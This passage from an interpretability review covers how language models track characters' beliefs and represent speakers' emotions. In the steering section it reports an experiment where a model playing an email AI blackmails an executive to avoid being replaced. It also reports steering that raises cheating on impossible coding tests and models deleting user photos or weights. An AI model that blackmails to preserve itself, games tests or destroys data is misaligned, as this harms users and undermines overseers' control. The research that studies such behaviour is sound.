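Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, extended the earlier work on boxes to stories about what people believe. In their dataset, CausalToM, two characters each fill a container, and the researchers can change any one name, container or content without spoiling the story. Of the fifteen models they tried, only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored above 80% both with and without statements about who can see whom.

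In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first in their category, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second. The model then copies the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle to the "beer" token, and those of Carla and the cup to the "coffee" token, so each drink's token records who put it where.

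Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. To answer it, the model uses lookbacks, like the models that recalled the contents of boxes. In each one, it copies a piece of reference information to two places. At the earlier place the copy serves as an *address*, and next to it is some information worth retrieving, the *payload*. At the later place the copy serves as a *pointer*. Attention connects the two, because the weight that a later token t gives to an earlier token s grows with the match between them:

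weight(t → s) ∝ exp( (W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d )

Here r_t and r_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training, and d is the number of dimensions in which the attention head compares them. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as they give a large product after the matrices transform them. This scheme suits a network that reads from left to right, because many different questions could follow the story. The network can store addresses as it reads the story and search them once a question appears.

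In the *binding lookback*, the pointer is "first character, first object", which the model has copied from "Bob" and "bottle" in the question to the last token before the answer. This pointer matches the address at "beer", and the payload is the ordering ID "first drink". In the *answer lookback*, that ID is the pointer. It matches the copy of the same ID at "beer", and the payload is the word "beer", which the model gives as its answer.

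Suppose the question is what Bob believes the *cup* contains. The pointer would be "first character, second object", which matches neither drink, so the right answer is "unknown". But if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee". The model processes the added sentence through a *visibility lookback*. It gives the sentence a visibility ID, leaves one copy at the sentence as an address and carries another to the words of the question as a pointer. The payload seems to be Carla's ordering ID. With that, the model can also search for the second character's drink, find "second drink" at "coffee", and finish with the answer lookback as before. Prakash and colleagues call this reading of the payload speculative. It rests on tests in which they blocked the added sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, and two characters are too few to settle it.

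### Testing each step by patching

The researchers checked the account on 80 pairs of stories by activation patching. In the experiment on the answer lookback, the right answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink. The other story introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order and has new drinks, and its right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the activations at the last token from the other story into the original at any of layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original and the right answer to neither story. The activations must therefore have carried a pointer to the first drink rather than the word "tea". After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had by then fetched the word.

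For the binding lookback, they used two stories that differ only in whether Bob's or Carla's sentence comes first, and swapped the activations at the drinks between them. The activation at "beer" still represented beer but now carried the address of a second drink, and the model answered with the other drink. This effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38. Between layers 20 and 34, they could also change the answer by swapping the ordering IDs at the names and containers while holding the drinks' activations fixed. When they let the drinks update as well, the answer largely stayed the same, since the pointer and address had changed together. Feng and Steinhardt found the same cancellation when they swapped the tags of both the names and the countries.

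The researchers tested the visibility lookback by taking a story in which one character cannot see the other and patching in activations from a version in which she can. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those at the question did the same after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither replacement was enough alone, but replacing both at once worked from layer 10 onwards. A lookback would produce this gap, because replacing only one side leaves a pointer and an address that do not match.

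The two other models showed the same pattern. Llama-3-70B also showed it on BigToM, a set of more varied stories that include actual false beliefs, though Prakash and colleagues describe that evidence as preliminary. On BigToM, the steps occurred in similar layers, but the directions that encoded the information were largely different. The model appears to follow the same procedure on both kinds of story but store the pointers in different subspaces, so a detector built on restaurant stories would probably not work on others.

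The restaurant stories are easier than Sally's in two ways. Their prompt gives the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". The stories also have no false beliefs, only gaps in what Bob and Carla know, whereas Sally's story requires the model to keep track of both the wrong location she believes and the right one.

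### Reading two points of view from the activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for both in the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their stories come from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and labelled it as true or false twice, first from the character's point of view and then from that of an all-knowing reader, whom they call the oracle. If Noor missed the swap, the statement is true for her and false for the oracle.

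Probes trained on each attention head at the last token could predict the oracle's label from many heads, especially in the middle layers. Probes on most heads did no better than chance on Noor's label, but those on a small group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy. Some heads encoded both labels, so a single probe could sort a statement by whether it was true for only the oracle, only Noor, both or neither.

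To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered along the probes' directions. Steering along the direction for "true for Noor and false for the oracle" raised Mistral's accuracy on stories in which the character misses the change from 33% to 66%. The direction for "true for Noor" and a random direction had almost no effect. The original 33% is worse than guessing between two options because the model usually gave the true state of affairs as the character's belief.

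The direction pushes the model towards answers on which the character and the oracle disagree, and accuracy fell on stories where they agree. In Mistral, the share of stories where the model got both versions right still rose, from 31% to 58%. In the other model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, it hardly changed, going from 37% to 38%. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the loss in accuracy to answers in an unusable format. Their directions also partly carried over to questions about what the character would do next.

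The word "self" in the title could mislead readers interested in the assistant, because Zhu and colleagues use it to mean the oracle's view, which is what is true in the story given all the information in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and describes the result as a distinction between self and other like the one involved in empathy. But the probe for "self" was trained on whether the pitcher contains almond milk. The stories are in the third person, the model plays no part in them, and none of the labels concerns how the assistant feels or behaves. The finding that a model can separate a character's view from the facts does not show that it can separate a character's traits from its own.

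### When the wording changes

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on twelve models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, with more controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the real probes had not succeeded just by having many parameters. They could read the oracle's label almost everywhere, with 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. This suggests that the label is easy to pick up in these stories, where the change always happens. The character's label was harder to read, with accuracy around 80% in Llama2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Accuracy rose with model size and, in the smaller models, with fine-tuning, which added up to 29 percentage points.

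The researchers then varied the prompt in four ways that leave the right labels unchanged:

- adding ten random tokens to the belief statement
- adding a second statement, taken from a different story
- specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story
- stating outright what the character believed at the start

Probes for the character's belief generally became less accurate with the first three and more accurate with the last. Probes for the oracle's belief stayed accurate, falling only to about 95% with the statement from another story. Surprisingly, clarifying the time did not help, though it should have removed an ambiguity. The model's record of who believes what thus depends on wording that should not matter, and is much less steady than its record of the facts.

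Bortoletto and colleagues also strengthened the weaker record. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for correct and incorrect belief statements, and added the resulting steering vector while the model generated its answer. This vector improved accuracy whether or not the character had seen the change, unlike the direction Zhu and colleagues used.

| Model | Steering | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both |
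|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (Zhu and colleagues) | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| | joint probe direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat (Zhu and colleagues) | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| | joint probe direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat (Bortoletto and colleagues) | none | 84% | 56% | 47% |
| | averaged difference | 97% | 94% | 91% |

### One store for what is believed and what is true

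Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models passages in which a character's belief contradicts the facts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They had the models complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". They randomized the order of the two sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. The base models needed a few worked examples before they answered reliably.

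Steele and colleagues search for a small set of directions that, when copied from one run to another, change the answer in a chosen way. They first looked for the directions that hold the colour. The directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real cup almost as strongly, at 87% to 95% of their full effect across three model families. So the model keeps the believed colour and the true colour in the same kind of store, which the researchers call a value slot.

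A different set of directions at the end of the question, which the researchers call a router, separates belief from fact. To test it, they took a passage that states a belief about another object in another colour, and copied part of its activations into a run that would otherwise have given the true colour of Anna's cup. In every case, the model switched to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is. It never named the colour from the other passage, so the copied activations determined whose view the model reported without transferring the passage's content. A separate router did the reverse, switching the answer from Anna's belief to the true colour. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random set of directions had almost no effect.

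In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. Patching showed, however, that the model does not use this distinction at the colour word to choose an answer. It chooses later, at the question, so a probe alone would have pointed to the wrong place. The router was less sensitive to wording than the character probes. After training on passages with "believes", it still worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

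Steele and colleagues connect this to the lookback. A passage can state Anna's belief or leave the model to infer it from what she saw. Inferred beliefs depend on visibility: when the researchers changed which painter Anna had watched, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed in 99% of cases. But the models represent both kinds of belief in largely the same directions. In the base models, directions fitted to one kind could steer the other with 74% to 97% of their full effect. The visibility lookback and a plain statement would then be two ways to fill the same slot. The evidence comes from a few short templates and from models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. One of the controls also failed in Qwen, which the researchers attributed to unnatural activations in the passages they copied from.

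### How reliable the answers are

Larger models are better at tracking characters' beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that three models with 3 billion parameters failed a simple test of who saw what, while three with 7 billion passed it, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on 60 items. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that false-belief accuracy also rises with size in the Olmo2 family. The study also includes a control question about the character who moved the object and therefore knows where it is. A model that used the shortcut of always naming the original location would get this question wrong.

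Many of the remaining errors may have little to do with belief. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) gave models a reliable record of the state of the world and found that belief reasoning alone accounted for a much smaller gap than earlier tests had suggested. Models often lose track of what happened before they reach the question of who knows it. This agrees with the results on crowded texts and with a limit that Prakash and colleagues found. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, their three models still answered well when nobody could see anyone else, but none could consistently handle statements about who saw whom. For newer systems, *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) concludes that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes to the tests can still cause errors.

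Models also have trouble with the user's own false beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested language models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. If a user writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and then asks whether she believes it, the right answer is yes, even though the belief is false. Models answered questions like this correctly 54.4% of the time on average. They were right 80.7% of the time when a third person held the false belief, and 92.1% of the time when they had to confirm true beliefs.

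The model may make this error because it judges whether the statement is true instead of whether the user believes it, as an assistant trained to correct mistakes might. The beliefs of a third person such as James would be easier to keep apart because the sentence gives a name to attach them to, whereas "I" in a chat refers to the user in one turn and to the assistant in the next. The figures are from 2024, so they are better evidence that this kind of error exists than of how often current models make it.

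### From beliefs to traits

A lookback begins with a question that names a character. The question about refusing the sister doesn't name anyone at the inn, so the model would have to keep the innkeeper's cruelty out of its reply without being told to. The same mistake with a belief would be for the assistant to tell the user, as fact, something that only Sally believes.

The lookback account gives some reason to expect that the cruelty would stay with the innkeeper. If the model records it beside the innkeeper's address, a later token should fetch it through a lookback only when that token holds a matching pointer, and a question about the sister does not create one. But attention has other uses, and a model may also pick up the general mood of earlier text, which needs no address. These experiments did not measure whether it did. They also provide no evidence about models that researchers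 have trained to give one named character's wrong answers, because those mistakes are stored in the weights and the context holds no address for them.

Steele and colleagues have come closest to testing what a model does when nobody asks about a character's beliefs. They used the prompt "The cup is", which mentions neither Anna nor reality. The models completed it with the true colour 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, so Anna's belief mostly stayed out of the answer. A companion paper by the same researchers reports that models also use the slot and a shared router for fictional and counterfactual passages, which makes the result more relevant to stories.

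If traits work in the same way, keeping the innkeeper's cruelty apart from the assistant would depend on what happens when the model starts to reply. The model can rely on the passage for the cup's true colour, but a chat rarely states the assistant's traits. The model therefore has to rely on the character it acquired in post-training and on what the conversation so far has implied about who is speaking.

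## How emotions are assigned to whoever is speaking

When a model begins a reply, its activations must determine whose attitude the next words will express. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the model uses the same directions in its activations for the emotions of the user, the assistant and the people in a story, but that these directions do distinguish the current speaker's emotion from the other party's.

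### Building the emotion vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "blissful", "smug" and "spiteful". For each word, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. In one story for "nervous", a man keeps wiping his palms on his jeans while he stares at a package addressed to someone else.

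They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at every token from the fiftieth on, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion e they averaged over tokens and stories and subtracted the average across emotions:

v(e) = mean activation on stories about e − mean activation across all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in English. To remove other features unrelated to emotion, the researchers ran principal component analysis on the activations from dialogues with no emotional content and took the main directions out of every vector. Each resulting vector is called an *emotion vector*. To measure an emotion at a token, they calculate how far the token's activations point along that emotion's vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

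The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that he has taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varies. As the dose rises from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector becomes less active. The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the map of emotions that psychologists have drawn from human ratings. The vectors' main axis, from unpleasant to pleasant, correlates with the human ratings at r = 0.81, and their second axis, from mild to intense, correlates at r = 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since simple models of word meaning might show the same structure.

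The procedure does not record who has the emotion. The vector for "spiteful" is an average over 1,200 stories with different characters, some narrating in the first person and others described in the third, so anything specific to one character should largely cancel out. If the model represents the spite as belonging to a particular character, such as an innkeeper, that information must come from something other than this vector.

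### Recalling who felt what

To test whether the model connects emotions to particular people, the researchers wrote 16 scenarios that give two people different emotions and then mention both again. Suppose Mara is angry and Tom is calm. At the word "angry", the "angry" vector is active from the early layers on, because the word alone is enough to activate it. At the next mention of Mara, the "angry" vector is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the "calm" vector stays low. At the next mention of Tom, the "calm" vector rises in the later layers and the "angry" vector stays low.

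The model seems to look up the emotion from the earlier sentence. The early layers have only a name or a pronoun, and the emotion appears after the layers where attention could have retrieved it. The lookup could use a tag like a binding ID or a lookback like the one for beliefs. Sofroniew and colleagues measured activations here but did not patch them, so they have not shown which token supplies the emotion or how the model finds it. Their scenarios also state each emotion in one word next to the person, just as the passages about capitals state each country.

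Between mentions, the vectors mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, but an earlier mood can persist. In another pair of prompts, a user writes that her marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then continues with an identical sentence about an anniversary party. In the early layers, the two versions barely differ once the wording is the same. In the late layers, the "happy" vector stays somewhat higher in the good version throughout that sentence, and the gap is pronounced just before the assistant replies. The mood of one sentence can therefore affect the model's activations on a later one that does not mention it, which is useful for answering this user but could be a problem after a cruel story.

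### The colon before the reply

In the study's transcripts, each turn opens with a label and a colon. The colon after "Assistant" is the last token before the reply, so any tone the model has prepared for the assistant should be detectable there. To distinguish that tone from the user's mood, the researchers wrote eight user messages for which the emotion of a sensible reply would mostly differ from the user's. One user has put his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. Another has not slept for 24 hours and plans to drive through the night to save money on a hotel.

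The emotion readings at the full stop that ends the user's message correlated only weakly with the readings at the colon (r = 0.11). The reading for the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood, which suggests that the model was preparing a caring answer. The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings at the colon, but only 0.59 with the readings at the user's full stop.

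Eight messages are a small sample, and the colon has the advantage of being right next to the reply. But the full stop is only a few tokens earlier, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The assistant should sometimes share the user's mood, so a correlation of 0.59 is not a sign of contamination. For example, one of the eight users has just learned that archaeologists dug up edible 3,000-year-old honey, and the assistant shares his delight.

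The model might represent the assistant's emotion at the colon using directions reserved for the assistant, or using directions for whoever is about to speak, who in this case is the assistant.

### Present speaker and other speaker

To decide between these, Sofroniew and colleagues needed conversations in which the user's and the assistant's emotions vary independently. They asked a model to write dialogues between a person and an AI and picked each speaker's emotion at random, so an excited user might talk to a melancholy assistant. They put the dialogues into the standard chat format. For each emotion, they could then compute four vectors instead of one, by averaging over either the user's turns or the assistant's turns and sorting the dialogues by either the user's emotion or the assistant's.

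| | On the user's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **User's emotion** | present speaker | other speaker |
| **Assistant's emotion** | other speaker | present speaker |

The vector for the user's joy on the user's turns pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the assistant's joy on the assistant's turns. The vector for the user's joy on the assistant's turns resembled the one for the assistant's joy on the user's turns. Vectors from different pairs were nearly *orthogonal* (at right angles), so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. If the model had a separate emotional record for each character, the vector for the user's joy should have been the same whether the user was talking or listening.

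Roughly, and as a simplification that the researchers did not fit as an equation, the activations at a token in X's turn of a conversation with Y are

activation ≈ content + p(emotion of X) + o(emotion of Y)

where p gives the present-speaker vector for an emotion and o the other-speaker vector. When the turn passes to Y, X's anger moves from p to o and Y's calm moves from o to p. No term stands for the user or the assistant as such.

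Sofroniew and colleagues got highly similar vectors when they repeated the experiment with "Person 1" and "Person 2" in place of the user and the assistant, and again when they presented the dialogues as a story that the assistant tells at a user's request. The original vectors, from stories about single characters, are closer to the present-speaker set than to the other-speaker set. Emotions are arranged the same way in both sets, with fear near anxiety and far from joy.

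The assistant can still have a temperament of its own. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model at the colon after "Assistant", using the same emotion vectors for both. After post-training, "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active at that point, while "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting questions (r = 0.90). Post-training changed which emotions the model activates when the assistant is about to speak, apparently without needing new directions to represent them. The comparison covers only that colon, so it does not show whether the model also made other characters gloomier.

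The researchers add that they cannot rule out that their probes missed representations specific to the assistant. Speakers in the dialogues show their assigned emotion in almost every turn, so the dialogues are useful for finding how the model represents expressed emotion, but they would probably not reveal a background state that is rarely expressed.

### Reactions to the other speaker

The other-speaker vectors seem to encode a response to the other party's emotion as well as the emotion itself. In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with both kinds of vector as it answered "Hi, Claude." The present-speaker vector for "desperate" made the assistant itself desperate, and it wrote that it had to get to its son's school because he was sick. The other-speaker vectors often made the assistant respond to someone else's emotion. With "angry" it apologised to the user for being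 upset about a situation nobody had mentioned, and with "afraid" it offered reassurance. Some outputs were close to gibberish, which tends to happen with strong steering.

The similarities between the emotion vectors are consistent with these replies. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For "the other speaker is afraid", the closest is "valiant", but "paranoid", "trapped" and "afraid" are also near, so the model may represent the present speaker as catching some of the fear as well as protecting against it. When the other speaker is nervous, the closest are "impatient" and "grumpy", which are unlikely to calm that speaker. The similarities are modest, with the highest around 0.36 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

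Intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with milder ones in the other (r = −0.47), as though the two balanced each other, but pleasantness showed no such relation. All of these patterns could reflect the habits of the model that wrote the dialogues. The researchers assigned emotions at random, but that model may have written better dialogue for natural pairs, such as anger met by an apology.

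In the inn scene, the traveller's fear should therefore appear along the other-speaker directions while the innkeeper talks, together with some expected reaction to it. In the dialogues studied, the expected reaction to a frightened person was largely protective. The innkeeper enjoys her fear, so the model would have to override that default to write him well.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

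Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that marks a character's emotion at every token of that character's speech, whether or not the emotion is relevant at that moment. They generated texts that open with a description of how someone feels and continue in one of five ways. They trained a single classifier on activations from all five kinds of text to identify which of 15 emotions the person felt. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

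| What the person does after the description | Accuracy on texts the classifier had not seen |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers did not trust these numbers, which on their own suggest that the model keeps track of a storyteller's sadness while he writes about joyful people. That would be close to separating the assistant from the innkeeper. The researchers suspected that the classifier had picked up quirks of the generated texts, because when they ran its directions over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low throughout, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotion.

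The accuracies suggest a possible source of such quirks. In four of the five conditions, the model that wrote the text knew the person's emotion and may have left faint traces of it in the wording. For the neutral topic, the researchers took existing dialogues without emotion and generated only an opening for them, so the dialogue itself could not contain such traces. Accuracy there was about half as high as in the other conditions but still nearly six times chance, so some information from the opening did reach the later tokens. However, attention could have copied it from the opening without any lasting state.

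The researchers also tried to capture the emotion a character feels but hides. They built vectors from 210 combinations of a felt emotion and a different displayed one, such as a man who is desperate after missing a promotion but stays calm in front of a colleague. The vectors instead responded to *deflection*, as when someone says "I am not angry" in a situation that would make most people angry. Steering towards the "afraid" deflection vector made a character who owes money to a violent man insist that he isn't afraid of anything.

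Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if the model has a lasting state for each character, that state is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to find and copy information from earlier tokens. An assistant that seems cheerful throughout a conversation might generate that cheerfulness anew at each step. A person's mood can persist because brain activity carries it forward. A language model may have less use for a persistent signal because it can look back at any earlier token.

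### Steering the assistant's conduct

The steering experiments show that the vectors also affect what the assistant does.

The first experiment tested the model's preferences. The researchers wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", and asked the model to choose between every pair. From the choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. The two examples scored 2465 and 583, respectively. The model's preference for an activity tended to rise with how strongly the activity activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and fall with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

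The researchers then steered on the words that describe half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size and sign of the effect closely matched the original correlation (r = 0.85). Steering also changed how the model evaluated the activities. With moderate "blissful" steering, it described defrauding the elderly as delightful and heartwarming. Attaching an emotion to a few words in the user's message thus changed a choice that the assistant made later.

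In the best-known experiment, the model plays an AI called Alex that handles email for a company. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often Alex used the affair to blackmail him. They steered the model throughout the test at a strength of 0.05, meaning 5% of the typical length of the residual stream vector at the steered layer.

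| Steering | Rate of blackmail in this scenario |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both lowered the rate of blackmail, so making the assistant feel bad does not by itself explain the results. A little anger raised the rate, but with more anger Alex exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering against "nervous" also raised the rate, and Alex then had fewer moral reservations about blackmail. The model was an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever blackmail in this scenario.

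Desperation had a similar effect in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Steering the model from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, nothing in the assistant's written reasoning looked desperate, so a reader of the transcript would not have noticed the cause.

These experiments show that present-speaker emotions affect conduct when researchers activate them artificially. They don't establish whether a *character's* emotion does so on its own, though one observation from the blackmail study is suggestive. As the model reads the company's emails, the "desperate" vector jumps at a message in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The same vector is active again later, while Alex reasons about the minutes it has left. Across six versions of the prompt, those with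 more "desperate" activation also led to more blackmail. But the versions with more desperate emails may also put Alex under more pressure, so the correlation does not establish that Kyle's desperation affected Alex's decision.

The system prompt tells the model to be Alex, so Alex is a role-play persona and not quite the assistant, though its job is very similar to the assistant's. Steering evidently affects the behavior of whoever the model is speaking as.

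### The innkeeper as the present speaker

The study includes no test in which the model writes a cruel character and then advises a user, so applying its findings to the inn scene is an inference. The assistant tells the inn scene as a story, like the dialogues that Sofroniew and colleagues presented as stories, so the innkeeper should be the present speaker when he talks. His pleasure in sending the traveller to the stable would then appear along directions such as "spiteful" and "smug", which would also be active if the assistant were being spiteful to the user. These directions do not encode that the emotion belongs to the innkeeper.

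If that is right, the spite is the innkeeper's because of when the model activates it. Suppose the scene is over and the user asks about her sister. To keep the spite out of its reply, the model has to register that the assistant is now speaking, and its attention has to retrieve what is relevant to the sister without retrieving the innkeeper's mood.

The evidence on the first case is fairly encouraging. The readings at the colon changed sharply from those at the end of the user's message. In a shorter account of the study, Sofroniew and colleagues write that the vectors follow a character's emotions during a story but "may return to representing Claude's" at the end, though they give no figure for how completely or how soon this happens. Role-play is harder, because the model has only an earlier instruction to show that the colon opens the innkeeper's reply and not the assistant's.

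There is less reason to be confident that attention would ignore an emotion unrelated to the question. In the prompts about the marriage, a mood from one sentence persisted into the next and was still there when the reply began. In the preference experiment, an emotion on earlier tokens changed a later choice. In both cases the assistant was answering a question about the thing that had the emotion, so it was right to use the emotion, and the results don't show what would happen with an unrelated one.

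An active vector also does not reliably indicate whose emotion it represents. When a user asked the model for a monologue by a fictional AI that begins to pursue its own survival, the "guilty" vector was strongly active as the model wrote it, most of all where the AI admits that it is now strategising around its purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vectors may respond to the ethics of the content even when it is fiction. The guilt could be the fictional AI's, or it could be the assistant's for writing the monologue. A present-speaker direction cannot distinguish the two, because both are speaking in a first-person monologue.

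Cruelty is a lasting trait, whereas emotions like those in the study come and go. The innkeeper is still cruel when he isn't showing it, so the model must either store his cruelty or be able to infer it again from the text. The study found no lasting emotional state, which makes the second more plausible for emotions. Traits might work differently, especially if the model has directions for kinds of person as well as for feelings. These dialogues can't show whether traits work differently, because the speakers have emotions but no personalities.

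### Evidence from other models

Sofroniew and colleagues studied a model made by their employer, and outsiders cannot examine its weights. They also did not release their code or stories. Other researchers have therefore had to rebuild the method on models with public weights.

The most faithful replication attempt is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the original prompts and ran them through the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions reappeared, with a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The intensity axis had almost the same correlation as in Claude, but only when all 171 emotions were included and only in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Gemma's base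 model has had no training as an assistant, so the map of emotions must come from pretraining.

Much of the map was already present in Gemma's embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before it considers context. Finding the map in another model is therefore weak evidence that the model follows anybody's feelings. A more relevant test used twelve short messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who has just received an eviction notice. By the scoring rule Hollowell had set, none of the twelve activated its own emotion's vector most strongly. After a correction for each vector's usual level, all twelve had the right emotion among the top 15, but Hollowell introduced the correction after seeing the failure and treats the result only as a clue. The test also used readings from the end of the user's message, where Claude's readings were weaker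 predictors too.

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the vectors on a smaller scale in two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The pleasantness axis again matched human ratings well, up to 0.76 and 0.83. The match for intensity depended on which model had written the stories, reaching at most 0.21 with Apertus's stories and 0.45 with Gemma's. This suggests that the vectors can inherit features of the stories used to build them. Neither of these studies steered a model or compared present and other speakers, so the central results on ownership rest on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone.

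*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a somewhat different pattern for pain. It extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by contrasting sentences about physical, social and other kinds of pain with sentences about fear, anger and similar states. In test conversations, the direction responded when someone harmed the model but not when the model observed a user suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. Steering along the pain direction also changed behavior, as desperation did in Claude. Qwen 2.5 models almost never chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights, but they did so in 51% to 94% of trials after steering or fine-tuning. Random directions of the same length had far less effect.

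This direction may represent the pain of whoever is saying "I", which in a chat with the assistant is the assistant. The researchers built it from sentences that end with "I feel:", and it responds more strongly to first-person pain than to someone else's. If it instead represented the model's own pain, it would conflict with the finding that no direction belongs to the assistant. The result for fear is compatible with the first interpretation. In Claude, "afraid" rose before replies to a user who had taken a dangerous dose, so a response to a suffering user may be the assistant's alarm on the user's behalf. Tagliabue and colleagues compared harm to the model with harm to the user. To distinguish the two interpretations, they would also need conversations in which the model voices a character in pain, where a direction that belonged to the assistant should stay inactive.

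## What separates the assistant from role-play personas and story characters

The emotion vectors in Claude represent the feelings of whoever is speaking, so they don't indicate whether the speaker is the assistant, a role-play persona or a story character. Danilov and colleagues searched for features that differ between these speakers. They worked mainly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google chat model with public sparse autoencoders.

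### Five speakers and a storyteller

The researchers began with 100 everyday messages, such as one about a broken luggage handle. They rewrote each message for each of 25 emotions in three ways, with the user directing the emotion at the model, feeling it about their own situation, or describing it in a third person. This gave 7,500 messages for the assistant. They also gave the messages to four role-play personas: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and a dog called Poppy. Messages directed at the model included details that suited the persona, and the rest were unchanged apart from the system prompt. Finally, they asked for 5,000 stories in which a character expresses one of the emotions. The collection has 42,500 samples, each with 50 tokens of reply.

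They recorded features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34, on the tokens between the user's turn and the reply, on "you" in the user's message and on "I" in the reply. Tens of thousands of features were active there, most of them irrelevant to the speaker. The researchers removed features that were rarely active, were about equally active for every speaker, or disappeared when they reworded the prompt, for example from "You are" to "Respond as".

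They tested the remaining features by steering at every token:

x ← x + α × m × d

where x is the residual stream, d is the feature's direction, m is the feature's highest activation in the collection and α is 2 or −2. Another language model compared the steered replies to twelve fixed prompts with unsteered ones. A feature stayed in the study only if its effect appeared in at least ten of twelve replies in at least two of six groups, which combined the three settings with the two signs of α. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

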